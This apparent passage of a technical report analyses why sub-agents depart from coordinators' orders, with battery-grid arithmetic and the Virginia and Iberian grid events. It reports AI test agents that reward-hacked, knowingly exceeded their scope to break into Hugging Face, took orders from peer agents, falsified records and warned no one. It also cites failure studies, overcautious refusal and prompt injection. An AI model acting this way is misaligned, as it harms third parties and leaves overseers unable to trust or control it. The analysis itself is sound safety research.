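Protective rules are different because they work as designed. Such a rule uses a local measurement to protect the unit's own equipment. A battery's inverter, which turns its direct current into alternating current, might disconnect whenever the voltage at its terminals stays below 80% of normal for a tenth of a second. The reading can be the same whether the cause is a short circuit in the next room or a fault caused by lightning on a distant line that will clear by itself. The manufacturer has a reason to write the rule for the worse case, since a burnt-out inverter costs the owner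 money while an unnecessary disconnection mostly affects other people. Battery 2 therefore disconnects during a dip it could have withstood, even though its setpoint is still 20 kilowatts. Large data centres have similarly switched to their own backup supply when the grid's voltage dipped.

A unit can also depart from the plan because its software has a different objective, even when its links work, its sensors are accurate and there is no emergency. Battery 4's owner wants it to last fifteen years, so its software stops discharging at 40% charge to limit wear. The coordinator's plan for the evening assumes the battery will go down to 20%. At nine o'clock the charge reaches 40%, and the output falls to zero. In the model of the two company divisions, this software would resemble a manager who cares only about his own division.

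Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, studied a conflict of this kind in a computer game. Players pick apples from six trees. The apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many are left, but a tree that loses its last apple disappears. The researchers compared human players, who were told to collect as many apples as they could, with agents built on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They also added a program that harvested without restraint, and removed apples at random one to three times per game.

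The people left more apples and trees standing than the language-model agents did, although both groups seemed to reach apples about equally often. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people held back from picking the last apple on a tree, while the agents tended to pick it. The agents did better when they could exchange messages, but still not as well as the people. The result doesn't establish whether the cause was selfish objectives or poor foresight, because an agent that destroys a tree also loses its own future apples. The game also had no coordinator, so it didn't test whether the agents would have obeyed an order to stop.

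A unit can act on its own because its information is false, in a way that would be reasonable if the information were correct. For example, Battery 1 is nearly full, but its charge gauge has drifted and reads 5%. The software cuts the output from 20 kilowatts to 2 to protect the cells, as the owner and the coordinator would both want if the battery were almost empty. Information can also mislead because it is incomplete. In the earlier example of an area that drew too much power from its neighbours, a unit that measured only frequency had no reason to produce more, even though its reading was correct.

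Language models can fill gaps in their information with guesses. In *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), researchers had a language model plan the work of a simulated crew of robots. The model invented nearly half of its planned actions when it had no list of what the robots could do, but 96% matched real abilities when it had one. The researchers also introduced eight faults. Without an outside check, the model sent out all eight faulty steps, and six of them made a robot move. Given a corrupted position reading, for example, it would estimate the position from the surrounding text and send the rover anyway. A simpler program would probably have stopped with an error when a coordinate was missing.

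In an intrusion, an intruder supplies the order or the information that the sub-agent acts on. An intruder who has stolen the coordinator's password sends battery 5 a setpoint of zero. The message has the right format and credentials, so the battery accepts it and stops producing. This is a departure even though the battery followed its instructions, because the real coordinator never gave the order. The evidence is a mismatch between the coordinator's log of orders sent and the battery's output. An intruder could instead alter the battery's measurements so that it acts on false information. With a language-model agent, an attacker may only have to put text where the model will read it, since the model receives both orders and ordinary data as text.

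The last cause is the unit's judgement that an order is wrong. To make it, the unit predicts the results of obeying and of doing something else, then compares them. At seven in the evening, with frequency already 0.06 hertz low, battery 3 receives an order to start charging at 20 kilowatts. Its software predicts that obeying will push the frequency much lower, treats the order as a probable mistake, and keeps supplying power. Refusing can protect the system if the judgement is correct. But the prediction depends on how accurate the unit's picture of the system is, and the comparison depends on its objective, so both of the earlier problems can also affect the judgement.

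Investigators can often find the cause by changing one condition and rerunning the event in a simulator. If battery 1 returns to 20 kilowatts when they correct the gauge reading, the false reading caused the departure. If battery 4 still stops at 40% charge with perfect information and a perfect link, they should look at its objective. The method works well for units that always respond to the same inputs in the same way. A language-model agent may respond differently each time, so investigators would have to run each version many times and compare how often the agent departs.

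### Mandates in ordinary language

A language-model agent can act on its own for any of these reasons, and also because it has to interpret its mandate. If frequency falls by 0.02 hertz, the droop rule adds exactly 1 kilowatt. A language model told to stay near 20 kilowatts unless the grid needs help might do nothing or go to 25, because the instruction can be read either way.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a catalogue of failures in teams of language-model agents. The first version drew on more than 200 tasks, seven software frameworks and six expert annotators. The current version covers 1,642 recorded runs. MAST sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: problems in how the task is specified, misalignment between agents, and poor checking or stopping at the wrong time.

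Misalignment between agents accounts for roughly a third of the failures, though the share depends on the version. Agent Communications Vault's *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which summarizes the earlier version, gives 37%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to a different set of agents, gives 32.3%. It presents that figure as its own result, but it also gives the same figure as MAST for agents that disobey the task specification (11.8%), so the 32.3% may come from MAST too.

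Most of the failures that MAST groups under "misalignment" involve confusion and poor communication, not agents defying one another. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* attributes 1.9% of all failures to agents ignoring another agent's input, 7.4% to agents drifting away from the task, and 6.8% to agents going ahead without asking about an unclear point. Restarted conversations and withheld information together add 3%. The remaining kind, which *LumiMAS* (2025) describes as a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its behaviour, accounts for about 13%. Disobeying the task specification, the failure closest to an unauthorised departure, isn't in this group because MAST counts it as a specification problem.

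These labels also describe what happened without identifying the cause. *LumiMAS*, a paper on monitoring agent teams, links "task derailment" both to instructions an attacker planted and to hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. In this report's terms, the planted instructions are an intrusion and the hallucination is a false picture.

The agent teams that MAST is based on shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that hold private information and act for different people or organisations, called principals. Some of the failures it lists have no counterpart in MAST, and in others an act that serves one principal fails another. Five batteries with five owners would be in this position. Battery 4 served its owner but failed the island when it stopped at 40% charge.

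### A simulated hospital team

Software tasks leave out most of what makes a physical system difficult. *From MAS to MARS* (Bai, Ding and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a physical system by having a team of language-model agents play the parts of hospital robots. A manager directs three subordinates. One guides healthcare workers to patients' rooms, one collects the workers' identity and specialty, and one displays information about the team. Each subordinate has a tool that only it may use. The manager has no such tool, and its job is to delegate, check the results and deal with problems. The tools return prepared text instead of operating a robot's navigation system or screen, so no machine moves in the study.

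The test is designed so that a patient arrives when the assigned healthcare worker is unavailable. The navigation robot should report this, and the manager should find a replacement or ask a person for help before the next task begins.

In the first study, the researchers ran the team ten times with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In five of the runs, the agents had a reference document that explained who could use each tool, who was responsible for each task and how to recover from a failure. The document raised the average score from 45% to 73%, but the score for handling problems was zero with or without it. The researchers found five kinds of failure that the document did not eliminate.

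| Failure | Runs, out of 10 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent uses a tool that belongs to another | 10 | The manager uses the information robot's tool |
| The manager does not deal with a reported failure in time | 10 | The navigation robot reports that the worker is unavailable, and the manager neither offers an alternative nor asks for help |
| Agents mix up their roles | 8 | The manager collects the information itself instead of delegating the task |
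| Agents do not follow the prescribed workflow | 4 | The manager fetches the display data in advance, and the display robot fetches them again |
| An agent skips a task or falsely reports it as complete | 2 | The manager claims to have finished a report that it never wrote |

In the researchers' example for the first row, the manager used the tool, so the coordinator was doing a sub-agent's job. The software evidently did not block the call, so the rule about who could use the tool worked only if the model followed it. The first row therefore does not show that sub-agents disobeyed in every run. The manager is also at fault when it handles failure reports late, but the delay can lead a sub-agent to act alone. A navigation robot that reports a problem and gets no useful answer has to wait or find its own solution, much like a battery with a broken link.

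Bai and colleagues then rebuilt the team in different software. The new design made the manager respond after every task and made each subordinate interpret its tool's result before reporting it. In 20 runs with GPT-4o, the average score rose to 89%, and problem handling rose from zero to 90%. They credit most of the improvement to the new lines of communication but acknowledge that the change of software may have contributed. In two of the 20 runs, the manager delegated nothing and made up the entire workflow.

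Another 20 runs used o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It planned in more detail than GPT-4o and asked for human help in 13 runs, compared with 5. But in 14 runs, compared with 4 for GPT-4o, an agent followed its own logic instead of an explicit instruction. In 9 runs, compared with none, an agent ignored the manager's request to correct its output. In one case, the manager listed what was missing from the navigation robot's result and supplied a template, but the robot did not fill it in. These nine runs are the study's closest examples of a sub-agent departing from a coordinator's order, although the order concerned only the format of a report.

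Some individual cases are hard to classify, which the totals don't show. In one run with o3, the standing instructions told the display robot to show the team's information in full, but the manager told it to show only part. The robot obeyed the manager, and the researchers counted this as a deviation, though either choice would have broken an instruction. In another run, the navigation robot refused to page staff because its role covered only locating people and guiding them. The researchers counted this as good behaviour, and in this report's terms it would be an authorised departure. In a third run, the navigation robot told the manager that a substitute worker was in Hallway A, when its tool had reported only that the original worker was unreachable. The manager accepted this, so both were wrong about where the staff were.

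The samples are small, there is only one scenario, and both models are now well behind the best available, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The difference between the models is still useful to a designer, because the model that was better at planning and asking for help was also more likely to follow its own reasoning instead of its instructions.

### The Hugging Face incident

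The models were much stronger in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two accounts of the break-in appeared on 26 August. One is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The other is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

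The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a particular piece of software and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

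From 8 July, agents began leaving messages for one another on a shared server. According to METR, about 1,200 of them had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% joined it.

Much of the motive came from a mistaken belief about scoring. Many agents had already got their flag by cheating, but they had read about the test online and expected an automatic scorer to check how they got it. They hoped to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. METR had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as assigned by another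 agent, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

Many of the agents also pursued a different goal from OpenAI's. OpenAI wanted to measure how well they could exploit the assigned software, but these agents sought a passing score by any route. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. It found that attempts to probe the test's infrastructure became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. It says this may have contributed to the incident. It also blames tasks that had no safe way to give up, unauthorised communication, and the agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals.

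The simple batteries have nothing like that readiness. The agents set up their own chain of command, in which one agent handed out hundreds of assignments and others passed work further down. They agreed on signals for holding or vetoing an action. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because running code on Hugging Face's systems went beyond what the user had asked for. Another agent, which had no authority to give orders, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

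Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. One agent held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a dataset, and dropped the idea when a second agent vetoed it as social engineering.

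A few agents refused to take part. METR describes one that called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it, and OpenAI quotes others that declined because the attack was "clearly unethical". But none of them warned a person. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling someone, and none that tried. Some agents reported their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were in charge.

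CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"?* distinguishes a case like this from a single program's mistake, such as sending an unauthorised email after a badly worded instruction. That distinction also limits what the incident can show about a lone sub-agent in a physical system. The agents acted collectively and encouraged one another to continue, so it is hard to say what each would have done alone. They were also in a software system, where they affected one another mainly through messages, shared files and stolen access. On a power grid, one unit's action affects all the others through the frequency, even if they never communicate. Finally, no coordinator was sending the agents new orders as they worked, and the limits they exceeded were the fixed limits of their tasks.

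A single research model, which OpenAI had never released, drove most of the activity in the incident, so many of the agents had the same training and tendencies. This part of the incident applies more directly to physical systems. If an operator installed the same language model in all five batteries, a misleading message or unclear instruction that caused one battery to act independently of the coordinator could affect the others in the same way at the same time.

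### Tests with robots and plant equipment

A brief search in October 2026 found no test since mid-year in which a language-model agent controlling robots or plant equipment departed from an orchestrator's order. In the two closest results, the language model was the coordinator. In *Physical Agentic AI*, it directed a simulated robot crew and sent out faulty steps of its own. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) is a benchmark for language models that direct a humanoid robot working with people. It examines whether the model keeps to safety constraints, and also highlights the opposite problem, overcompliance, in which a model is so cautious that it disrupts useful work.

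An overcautious sub-agent can also depart from its orders. If battery 2 is told to avoid any risk to the equipment, its language model might refuse a normal 20-kilowatt setpoint because all use causes some wear. The refusal would be unauthorised, even though it resulted from an attempt to follow a safety rule.

The 2025 hospital study is therefore still the closest evidence on the central case, although its robots existed only as text. It can show that a language model sometimes ignores a manager's request, but not how often one would do so while real equipment was running, or whether it would respond differently when its readings changed from second to second.

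### Misreading an order and knowingly exceeding it

A battery controlled by a language model and instructed to stay near 20 kilowatts unless the grid needs help might go to 25 for two different reasons. The model might misread a small drop in frequency as a need for help. Or it might write that the grid is fine and that 25 is outside its instruction, then go to 25 anyway, which would be knowingly exceeding its mandate. "Knowingly" here means only that, before taking the action, the model wrote that it was not allowed. It isn't a claim about what the model experiences.

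The meter shows 25 kilowatts whether a sub-agent misread its mandate or knowingly exceeded it, but a record of the model's reasoning can sometimes distinguish the two. In the Hugging Face incident, agents wrote that the attack was out of scope before they joined it. METR looked for signs of misreading in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. This is good evidence that at least some agents knowingly exceeded their mandates and that misreading was not the main explanation.

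The evidence is weaker in the other direction, because an agent that never mentions the limits of its task may have misread them, lost track of them, or not written about them. What the agent writes may also differ from what caused its action. METR cautions that it relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts and that these systems are often unreliable. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts.

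Some cases fit neither description. The agent that waited for "GO" understood that its user had not authorised the action, so it had not misread the task. It erred by accepting permission from another agent. The display robot in the hospital study had two conflicting instructions and would have broken one of them however well it understood both.

Bai and colleagues' results don't show what caused most of the failures they counted. The reference document stated the rules about tools clearly, yet an agent broke them in all five runs that included the document, so missing information was not the whole explanation. The model could have misunderstood the rules, failed to apply them at the right moment, or disregarded them, and the count would be the same in each case.

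A more direct test would give an agent the same situation many times and change only the wording of the order. If clearer wording makes the departures much less frequent, many of them were probably misreadings. If they continue at the same rate, something else is responsible. OpenAI partly did this in an experiment after the incident, which found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. But the experiment changed the instructions and the software together, so it can't show how much the wording mattered.

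Tracing the behaviour back to training would take longer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The operator of a grid or a fleet would have to decide much sooner whether to leave the unit connected.

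## What one unit's independent action does to the rest of the system

An operator can safely leave a unit connected while it acts independently, depending on how its actions affect the other units. For the island of five batteries, this effect can be calculated with arithmetic.

### One battery drops out

Each battery supplies 20 kilowatts of the 100-kilowatt load and can supply 25 at most. Suppose battery 3's output drops to zero and no longer follows the droop rule. The other four have to supply the missing 20 kilowatts. Together they add 200 kilowatts for each hertz that frequency falls, so frequency falls by 20 ÷ 200 = 0.1 hertz, and each of the four increases its output by 5 kilowatts to its limit of 25.

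Nobody on the island loses power, and frequency returns to target once the coordinator raises the four setpoints to 25. But the island then has no headroom left, so it can't supply even a small increase in demand. A person watching only the frequency would miss this.

If battery 3 charges at 10 kilowatts instead, the other four have to supply 30 kilowatts more, 20 to replace its output and 10 to charge it. They have only 20 kilowatts of headroom, so frequency keeps falling after all four reach their limit, until relays disconnect 10 kilowatts of load.

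| Battery 3's output | Gap for the others | Frequency error | Output of each other battery | Load that loses power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kW (obeys) | 0 kW | 0 Hz | 20 kW | None |
| 12 kW | 8 kW | −0.04 Hz | 22 kW | None |
| 0 kW | 20 kW | −0.10 Hz | 25 kW | None |
| −10 kW (charges) | 30 kW | Beyond −0.10 Hz | 25 kW | 10 kW |

In general, the other units can make up for a departure if:

gap ≤ sum, over the other units, of (maximum output − present output)

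The gap is what the unit was supplying minus what it supplies now. A surplus has the opposite effect. If battery 3 jumps to 25 kilowatts without an order, the other four each drop by 1.25 kilowatts and frequency rises by 0.025 hertz. Each of them could drop by 20 kilowatts before reaching zero, so the island has far more room for a surplus than for a shortage.

The condition leaves out whether the other units can deliver their spare capacity in time, whether the cables can carry it, and whether the batteries hold enough charge to sustain it. It also assumes that the other units keep following the droop rule whatever happens to the frequency, which is its most dangerous assumption. Suppose each battery also has a protective rule that disconnects it when frequency is 0.08 hertz low. When battery 3 drops to zero, the other four have 20 kilowatts of headroom, enough to cover the loss, but droop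 brings out all of it only once frequency has fallen by 0.1 hertz. The four batteries disconnect before then, and the island loses power.

### One agent that never changes its value

A unit can also disturb the others through the information it sends, even while it supplies its full share of power. Some systems without a central controller use a consensus protocol, in which each agent repeatedly moves its value towards the average of its neighbours' values. The averaging design that Dörfler and colleagues prefer for microgrids is related to this protocol.

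Suppose the five batteries use such a protocol to agree on a setpoint. In each round, every battery replaces its value with the average of all five. Four batteries start at 20 and battery 5 starts at 0. If all five follow the rule, they agree on 80 ÷ 5 = 16 after one round and stay there. If battery 5 stays at 0, the other four still move to 16, but in the next round they average four 16s and a 0, which gives 12.8, and the round after that gives 10.24. Each round multiplies their value by 4/5, so it is about 0.2 after 20 rounds and continues towards 0.

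The constant value wins because the other agents keep adjusting to it and it never adjusts to them. The four can stop only when their common value equals the average of all five, and that happens only at battery 5's value. Nothing pulls them back towards 20, because the protocol keeps no record of where they started. If battery 5 holds any value *c*, the others' value after *t* rounds is:

value = *c* + (20 − *c*) × 0.8^*t*

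A larger group only delays the result. With 99 ordinary agents and one that stays at 0, the value falls by 1% each round and has halved after 69 rounds.

The physical effect can be worse than losing a battery. Suppose battery 5 is working normally, with a setpoint of 20, and only the value it sends is stuck at 0. Once the other four setpoints have fallen to zero, battery 5 supplies its maximum of 25 kilowatts and the others have to supply the remaining 75 kilowatts through droop alone. That requires a frequency drop of 75 ÷ 200 = 0.375 hertz. This is nearly four times the drop when battery 3 went to zero, even though no battery has lost any capacity.

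A battery that stopped sending values would do no harm here, because the other four would average their own values and stay at 20. An agent going silent matters more when most agents have few neighbours. Pirani and colleagues note that many networks have a few highly connected hubs, and that removing those hubs splits the network into separate parts. Agents can also guard against a false value by discarding extreme ones, though this works only under certain conditions.

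### Losing sight of one neighbour

A missing value can do great harm even when it concerns a neighbour that hardly matters. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) proves this for a broad class of systems without a coordinator. In the paper's model, each agent chooses from a finite list of actions and receives a payoff that depends on what all the agents choose. At each step, one agent, picked at random, switches to the action with the highest payoff. The designer has set the payoffs so that any switch that helps the agent helps the whole system by the same amount, which makes this a potential game. As long as each agent knows what the others are doing, their separate choices improve the system's performance.

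When agent 1 loses its link to agent 2, it has to estimate its payoffs without knowing agent 2's action, perhaps by assuming the best case, the worst case or the average. The two agents are only weakly coupled: agent 2 can change agent 1's payoff by at most a small amount ε, on a scale where the best possible state of the system scores 1. Brown and colleagues prove that for any ε above zero, however small, there is a system in which the best state the agents can settle in after losing this link is at most ε times as good as the worst state they could have settled in with it. This holds for any reasonable way of estimating the payoffs.

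A small error can do a lot of damage because it can recur. Agent 1 misjudges a close choice and makes the system slightly worse. The other agents adapt, and agent 1 then faces another close choice and misjudges that one too. Each mistake does little harm, but a system with enough possible states allows a very long series of them.

Having fewer possible combinations of actions therefore limits the damage. Brown and colleagues show that if the agents have fewer than *k* combinations, the system's score is at least 1 − 8ε(*k* − 1). This applies when agent 1's estimate lies between its worst and best cases and the agents nearly always choose the action that looks best but occasionally try another. Five batteries that can only be on or off have 32 combinations, so with ε = 0.001 the score is guaranteed to be at least about 0.74. If each battery has ten output levels, there are 100,000 combinations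 and the formula gives no guarantee.

Shared aims don't always make independent action safe. In the model of two company divisions, managers who cared equally about both could safely decide for themselves. But Brown and colleagues find that when agents occasionally choose at random, losing a single link can lead to arbitrarily bad states even if every agent's payoff is the score of the whole system. The system is safe again, with a score of at least 1 − ε, if all the other agents also lose their information about agent 2 and assume that it is doing what suits them best. When only agent 1 lacks the information, its choices conflict with those of agents that have it. Brown and colleagues caution against treating this as a reason to cut links deliberately.

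These proofs show that bad cases exist but don't establish how common they are. The agents in the model have no memory and no information about each other's payoffs. A real battery that receives no signal from its neighbour could operate as if the neighbour were still doing what it did a minute ago, which may often be good enough.

### How much non-compliance a unit can tolerate

Butler and Paré (2024), in *Resilience to Non-Compliance in Coupled Cooperating Systems*, take a more practical approach and calculate how far an agent's neighbours can fall short before the agent itself is in danger. Each agent has a safety limit, such as a maximum temperature. If it can't stay within the limit by its own efforts, it asks its neighbours to adjust, and they commit to do so. The agent remains able to stay safe if:

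total shortfall of its neighbours ≤ its true maximum capability − the capability it declared when it asked for help

The formula measures each shortfall by its effect on the agent's safety. It has the same form as the condition for the batteries, with the capability the agent held back as headroom.

A designer can adjust this reserve. An agent with a cautious setting steers away from its limit early and requests more help than it needs. An agent with a bolder setting waits until it is close to the limit and plans to use everything it has. Past a certain point the reserve is zero, and the formula leaves no margin for broken commitments.

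Butler and Paré tested the idea in a simulation of an infection that spreads among three linked populations. Each population could treat people to speed up recovery and had a limit on the share infected, which was 10% for population 1. Partway through, the researchers cut the maximum treatment rate from 0.75 to 0.6. Population 1 went over its limit with the bold setting but stayed below it with the cautious one. However, the cut applied to all three populations, so the simulation tested a general loss of capacity rather than one neighbour breaking its commitment.

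Caution also has a drawback, because an agent that asks for too much uses up its neighbours' resources while its own stand idle. The bound depends on strong assumptions: the agent must know its neighbours' current states and the equations that connect them, and all the agents must be trying to cooperate. The bound applies to a single moment, so the agent would have to recalculate it as conditions change. Butler and Paré leave noise, uncertainty and malicious agents to later work.

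### The Virginia data centres

Two recent events on real grids tested these ideas at a scale no laboratory could. In both, many units disconnected themselves within about a minute or two. The grid in Virginia recovered within minutes, while those of Spain and Portugal collapsed.

A data centre's controls switch it to its own batteries and generators when the grid's voltage moves outside a set range. On 10 July 2024, such controls took about 1,500 megawatts of load off a grid in the eastern United States. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces the event to a failed lightning arrester on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic switches disconnected the line within 66 milliseconds, then reconnected it several times in case the fault had cleared, which is normal because many faults are brief. This fault was permanent, so the line faulted six times in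 82 seconds, and each time the voltage nearby dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal.

Some of the data centres had a counter for these dips. A typical setting moved the building to backup power after three dips in one minute and kept it there until somebody switched it back by hand. Batteries can carry a building through a dip of a twentieth of a second, but the counter was set to respond to a routine series of them as if the supply were failing. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid and did not return for hours. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, which the grid handled easily.

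According to PJM, which coordinates the grid in Virginia and other eastern states, a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia failed at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, and data centres with a combined load of 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. With less power flowing through the lines, the voltage rose, which caused a second group of data centres, with a load of 1,099 megawatts, to disconnect from the grid. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, more than twice the roughly 1,500 megawatts involved in a similar event in February 2025.

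*Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's measurements. Load across PJM's area fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, and frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz. The area control error rose from −246 to +3,928 megawatts, meaning that PJM was generating far too much power. Operators reduced generation and brought the error back within limits in nine minutes, when the standard allows 30. To lower the voltage, automatic protection and operators disconnected capacitor banks, which raise it, and connected reactors, which reduce it. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

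PJM and the local utility, Dominion Energy, describe their findings as preliminary, and some details are still inconsistent. The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, more than the net drop either organisation measured, possibly because some load had already returned. Dominion's timeline puts the second wave at 7:57:40, ten seconds after the last attempt to reconnect the faulty line, so another voltage dip may have contributed to it, along with the high voltage. But PJM's readings reached their lowest point almost a minute earlier.

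There is less doubt that the data centres were mostly following their settings. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said they were "too sensitive" and should have stayed connected during a fault that the grid's protection had cleared normally. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing power to its servers is very expensive. He blames a lack of coordination, since the people who set the counters had not accounted for how utilities reconnect their lines. At the time, no enforceable national standard told data centres which disturbances they had to ride through, although regulators had just ordered work on new standards.

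### The Iberian blackout

Voltage also rose in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), it was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and its first caused by overvoltage.

The explanation depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment on an alternating-current grid without doing any net work. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. On that day many Spanish power stations were absorbing it, so the grid relied on them to hold its voltage down as well as to generate electricity.

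Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* details the panel's findings. In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to oscillate across the grid. Operators in Spain and France stopped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. These measures also raised the voltage, so part of the danger came from the coordinators' correct actions.

From 12:32, large solar and wind plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Most of these plants operated at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. As their output fell, they absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage.

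At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada, removing 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected around Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more across several provinces within the next two seconds. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for those still connected. At 12:33:19 the peninsula began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and five seconds later its last link to France had disconnected.

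Automatic load shedding worked as intended, but it was designed for a shortage of generation, which lowers frequency. Disconnecting customers helps restore frequency, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the lost load at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, all the demand on both mainland grids.

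Many of the units involved had followed the rules. Spanish regulations provided for renewable plants to run at a fixed power factor. They also allowed the 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Some plants could therefore comply with the rules and still disconnect at the highest voltage the operator was allowed to use. These permitted disconnections contributed to the blackout in Spain and Portugal.

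Other units broke the rules. Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the disconnections did not comply with the requirements, and pv magazine adds that some plants had set their overvoltage protection below the legal limits. Several conventional power stations also failed to absorb as much reactive power as the operator had asked for. The rules required them to match the requested value at least 75% of the time, but set no response time and no financial penalty for missing the target. The panel could not establish a cause for some disconnections because the owners had no fault records or the generators were unmonitored rooftop solar.

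How to share the blame is still disputed. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), called for a review of protection settings to prevent "incorrect disconnections" by generators. ENTSO-E's panel found problems on the operator's side too. Staff manually switched the reactors that lower the voltage, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. They had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip, and had no time to reconnect them. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, found that the number of scheduled power stations able to control voltage that day was the lowest recorded in 2025. One had dropped out the night before, and nobody had replaced it. ENTSO-E's panel did not assign liability, which is a matter for the national authorities.

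### Why one grid recovered

Size is part of the difference. The load that disconnected in Virginia was just under 4% of PJM's total, while the roughly 2,500 megawatts of generation that Spain lost before the collapse equaled about 8% of Iberian demand. But the way the disturbance spread was more important. The panel's simulations suggest that the peninsula's grid could have survived the initial disturbance if it had been able to absorb more reactive power.

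In Virginia, the first wave of disconnections was 2,970 megawatts, and the second was 0.37 times as large. If more waves had followed at that ratio, the total would have levelled off at 2,970 ÷ (1 − 0.37), or about 4,700 megawatts. In Spain, the three large losses grew from 355 to 727 to 928 megawatts, and a cascade that keeps growing stops only when nothing is left to disconnect. The ratios are a rough guide, because megawatts of lost output don't measure the effect on voltage, and the voltage in Spain was already rising for other reasons.

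The ratio stayed low in Virginia because nearby generators automatically absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose, and overvoltage protection disconnected capacitor banks. Much of the equipment that responded therefore counteracted the disturbance. In Spain, the renewable plants did not respond to voltage until they disconnected, and an operator had to switch on the reactors. Only 22 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the loss of step with Europe, too little time for operators to intervene.

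The departures also had different effects on the balance of power. A data centre that leaves the grid has its own supply, and it leaves behind a surplus that generators can remove by reducing their output. According to Wharton's figures, the flow of power out of PJM's area also rose from 2,119 to 5,304 megawatts in half a minute, so neighbouring grids initially took more than four-fifths of the surplus. A power station that disconnects leaves a shortage, and the Iberian peninsula lost its connection to the neighbours that could have helped to fill it.

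The timing also helped PJM. On a hot summer morning with nearly 100,000 megawatts of demand, many power stations were running well above their minimum output and could reduce it. Savalia points out that machines already at minimum can't go lower, so a departure of the same size on a mild night would be harder to absorb.

### Many units with one rule

Grid operators normally plan for the loss of any single large element, such as a power station or a line, and call a grid that can withstand this "N-1 secure". According to Digital Substation, the operators' calculations showed that the Iberian grid was N-1 secure that morning. The calculations may well have been right, but the test only covers units failing one at a time.

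The batteries show why this assumption matters so much. Suppose an island has *n* identical batteries, each supplying *p* kilowatts with a maximum of *m*, and *k* of them drop to zero. The others can cover the loss if *k* × *p* ≤ (*n* − *k*) × (*m* − *p*), which simplifies to:

*k* ÷ *n* ≤ (*m* − *p*) ÷ *m*

With *p* = 20 and *m* = 25, the island can lose one-fifth of its batteries without a shortage, which is one out of five or 20 out of 100. A single battery disconnecting on its own matters less on a larger island, but a rule that disconnects more than a fifth of the batteries causes a shortage on an island of any size.

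Suppose each of 100 batteries has a 5% chance of dropping out on any evening. If they drop out independently, about five do so on an average evening, and the chance of losing more than 20 is roughly one in 50 million. If they all run the same software and drop out under the same conditions, the average is still five, but none drop out on 95 evenings in every hundred, and on the other five they all do and the whole island goes dark. An operator who tested one battery at a time would measure the same 5% in both cases.

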